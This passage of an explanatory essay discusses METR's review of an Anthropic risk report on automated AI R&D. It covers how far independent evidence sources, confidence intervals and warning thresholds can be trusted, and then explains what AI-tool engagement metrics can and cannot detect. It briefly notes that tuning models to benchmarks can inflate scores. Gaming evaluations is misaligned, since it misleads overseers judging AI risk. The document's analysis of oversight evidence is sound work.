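METR's conclusion is more credible because its sources can go wrong in different ways. Tuning a model to benchmarks can inflate its scores without affecting records of computing power, and employees' optimism affects neither the scores nor the records. The sources aren't fully independent, though, since the employees have probably seen the benchmark results. Outsiders also can't check the whole argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible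 interpretations.

The right standard of proof depends on the consequences of a mistake. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so the benchmark data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. That uncertainty would be a reason to delay a marketing claim, but delaying an early warning until the whole interval is above 2 could mean acting too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the warning threshold already. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

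Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, with its weak staff survey, shows the danger of relying on too little evidence. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low without other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

### What engagement measures well

Companies can answer questions about use itself directly from engagement metrics. The number of active users shows how far a tool has spread through a company and which teams might need training. It also shows when to cancel licences, since a tool nobody opens isn't helping anyone. Token counts show how much computing capacity a vendor needs and how large next month's bill will be.

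Engagement metrics are also good for detecting sudden failures. If developers at a large company see 50,000 suggestions a day and normally accept 30%, chance alone would move that rate by only about 0.2 percentage points from day to day, assuming each decision is independent. Real decisions aren't independent, so the rate will vary more, but a drop to 20% the morning after an update almost certainly means that something broke. The company can act on that drop without knowing how much a normal suggestion helps.

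An alert triggered only by falling use will miss some failures. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant for an experiment, users at first put more effort into refining their searches. They lost confidence only gradually, and then came back less often.
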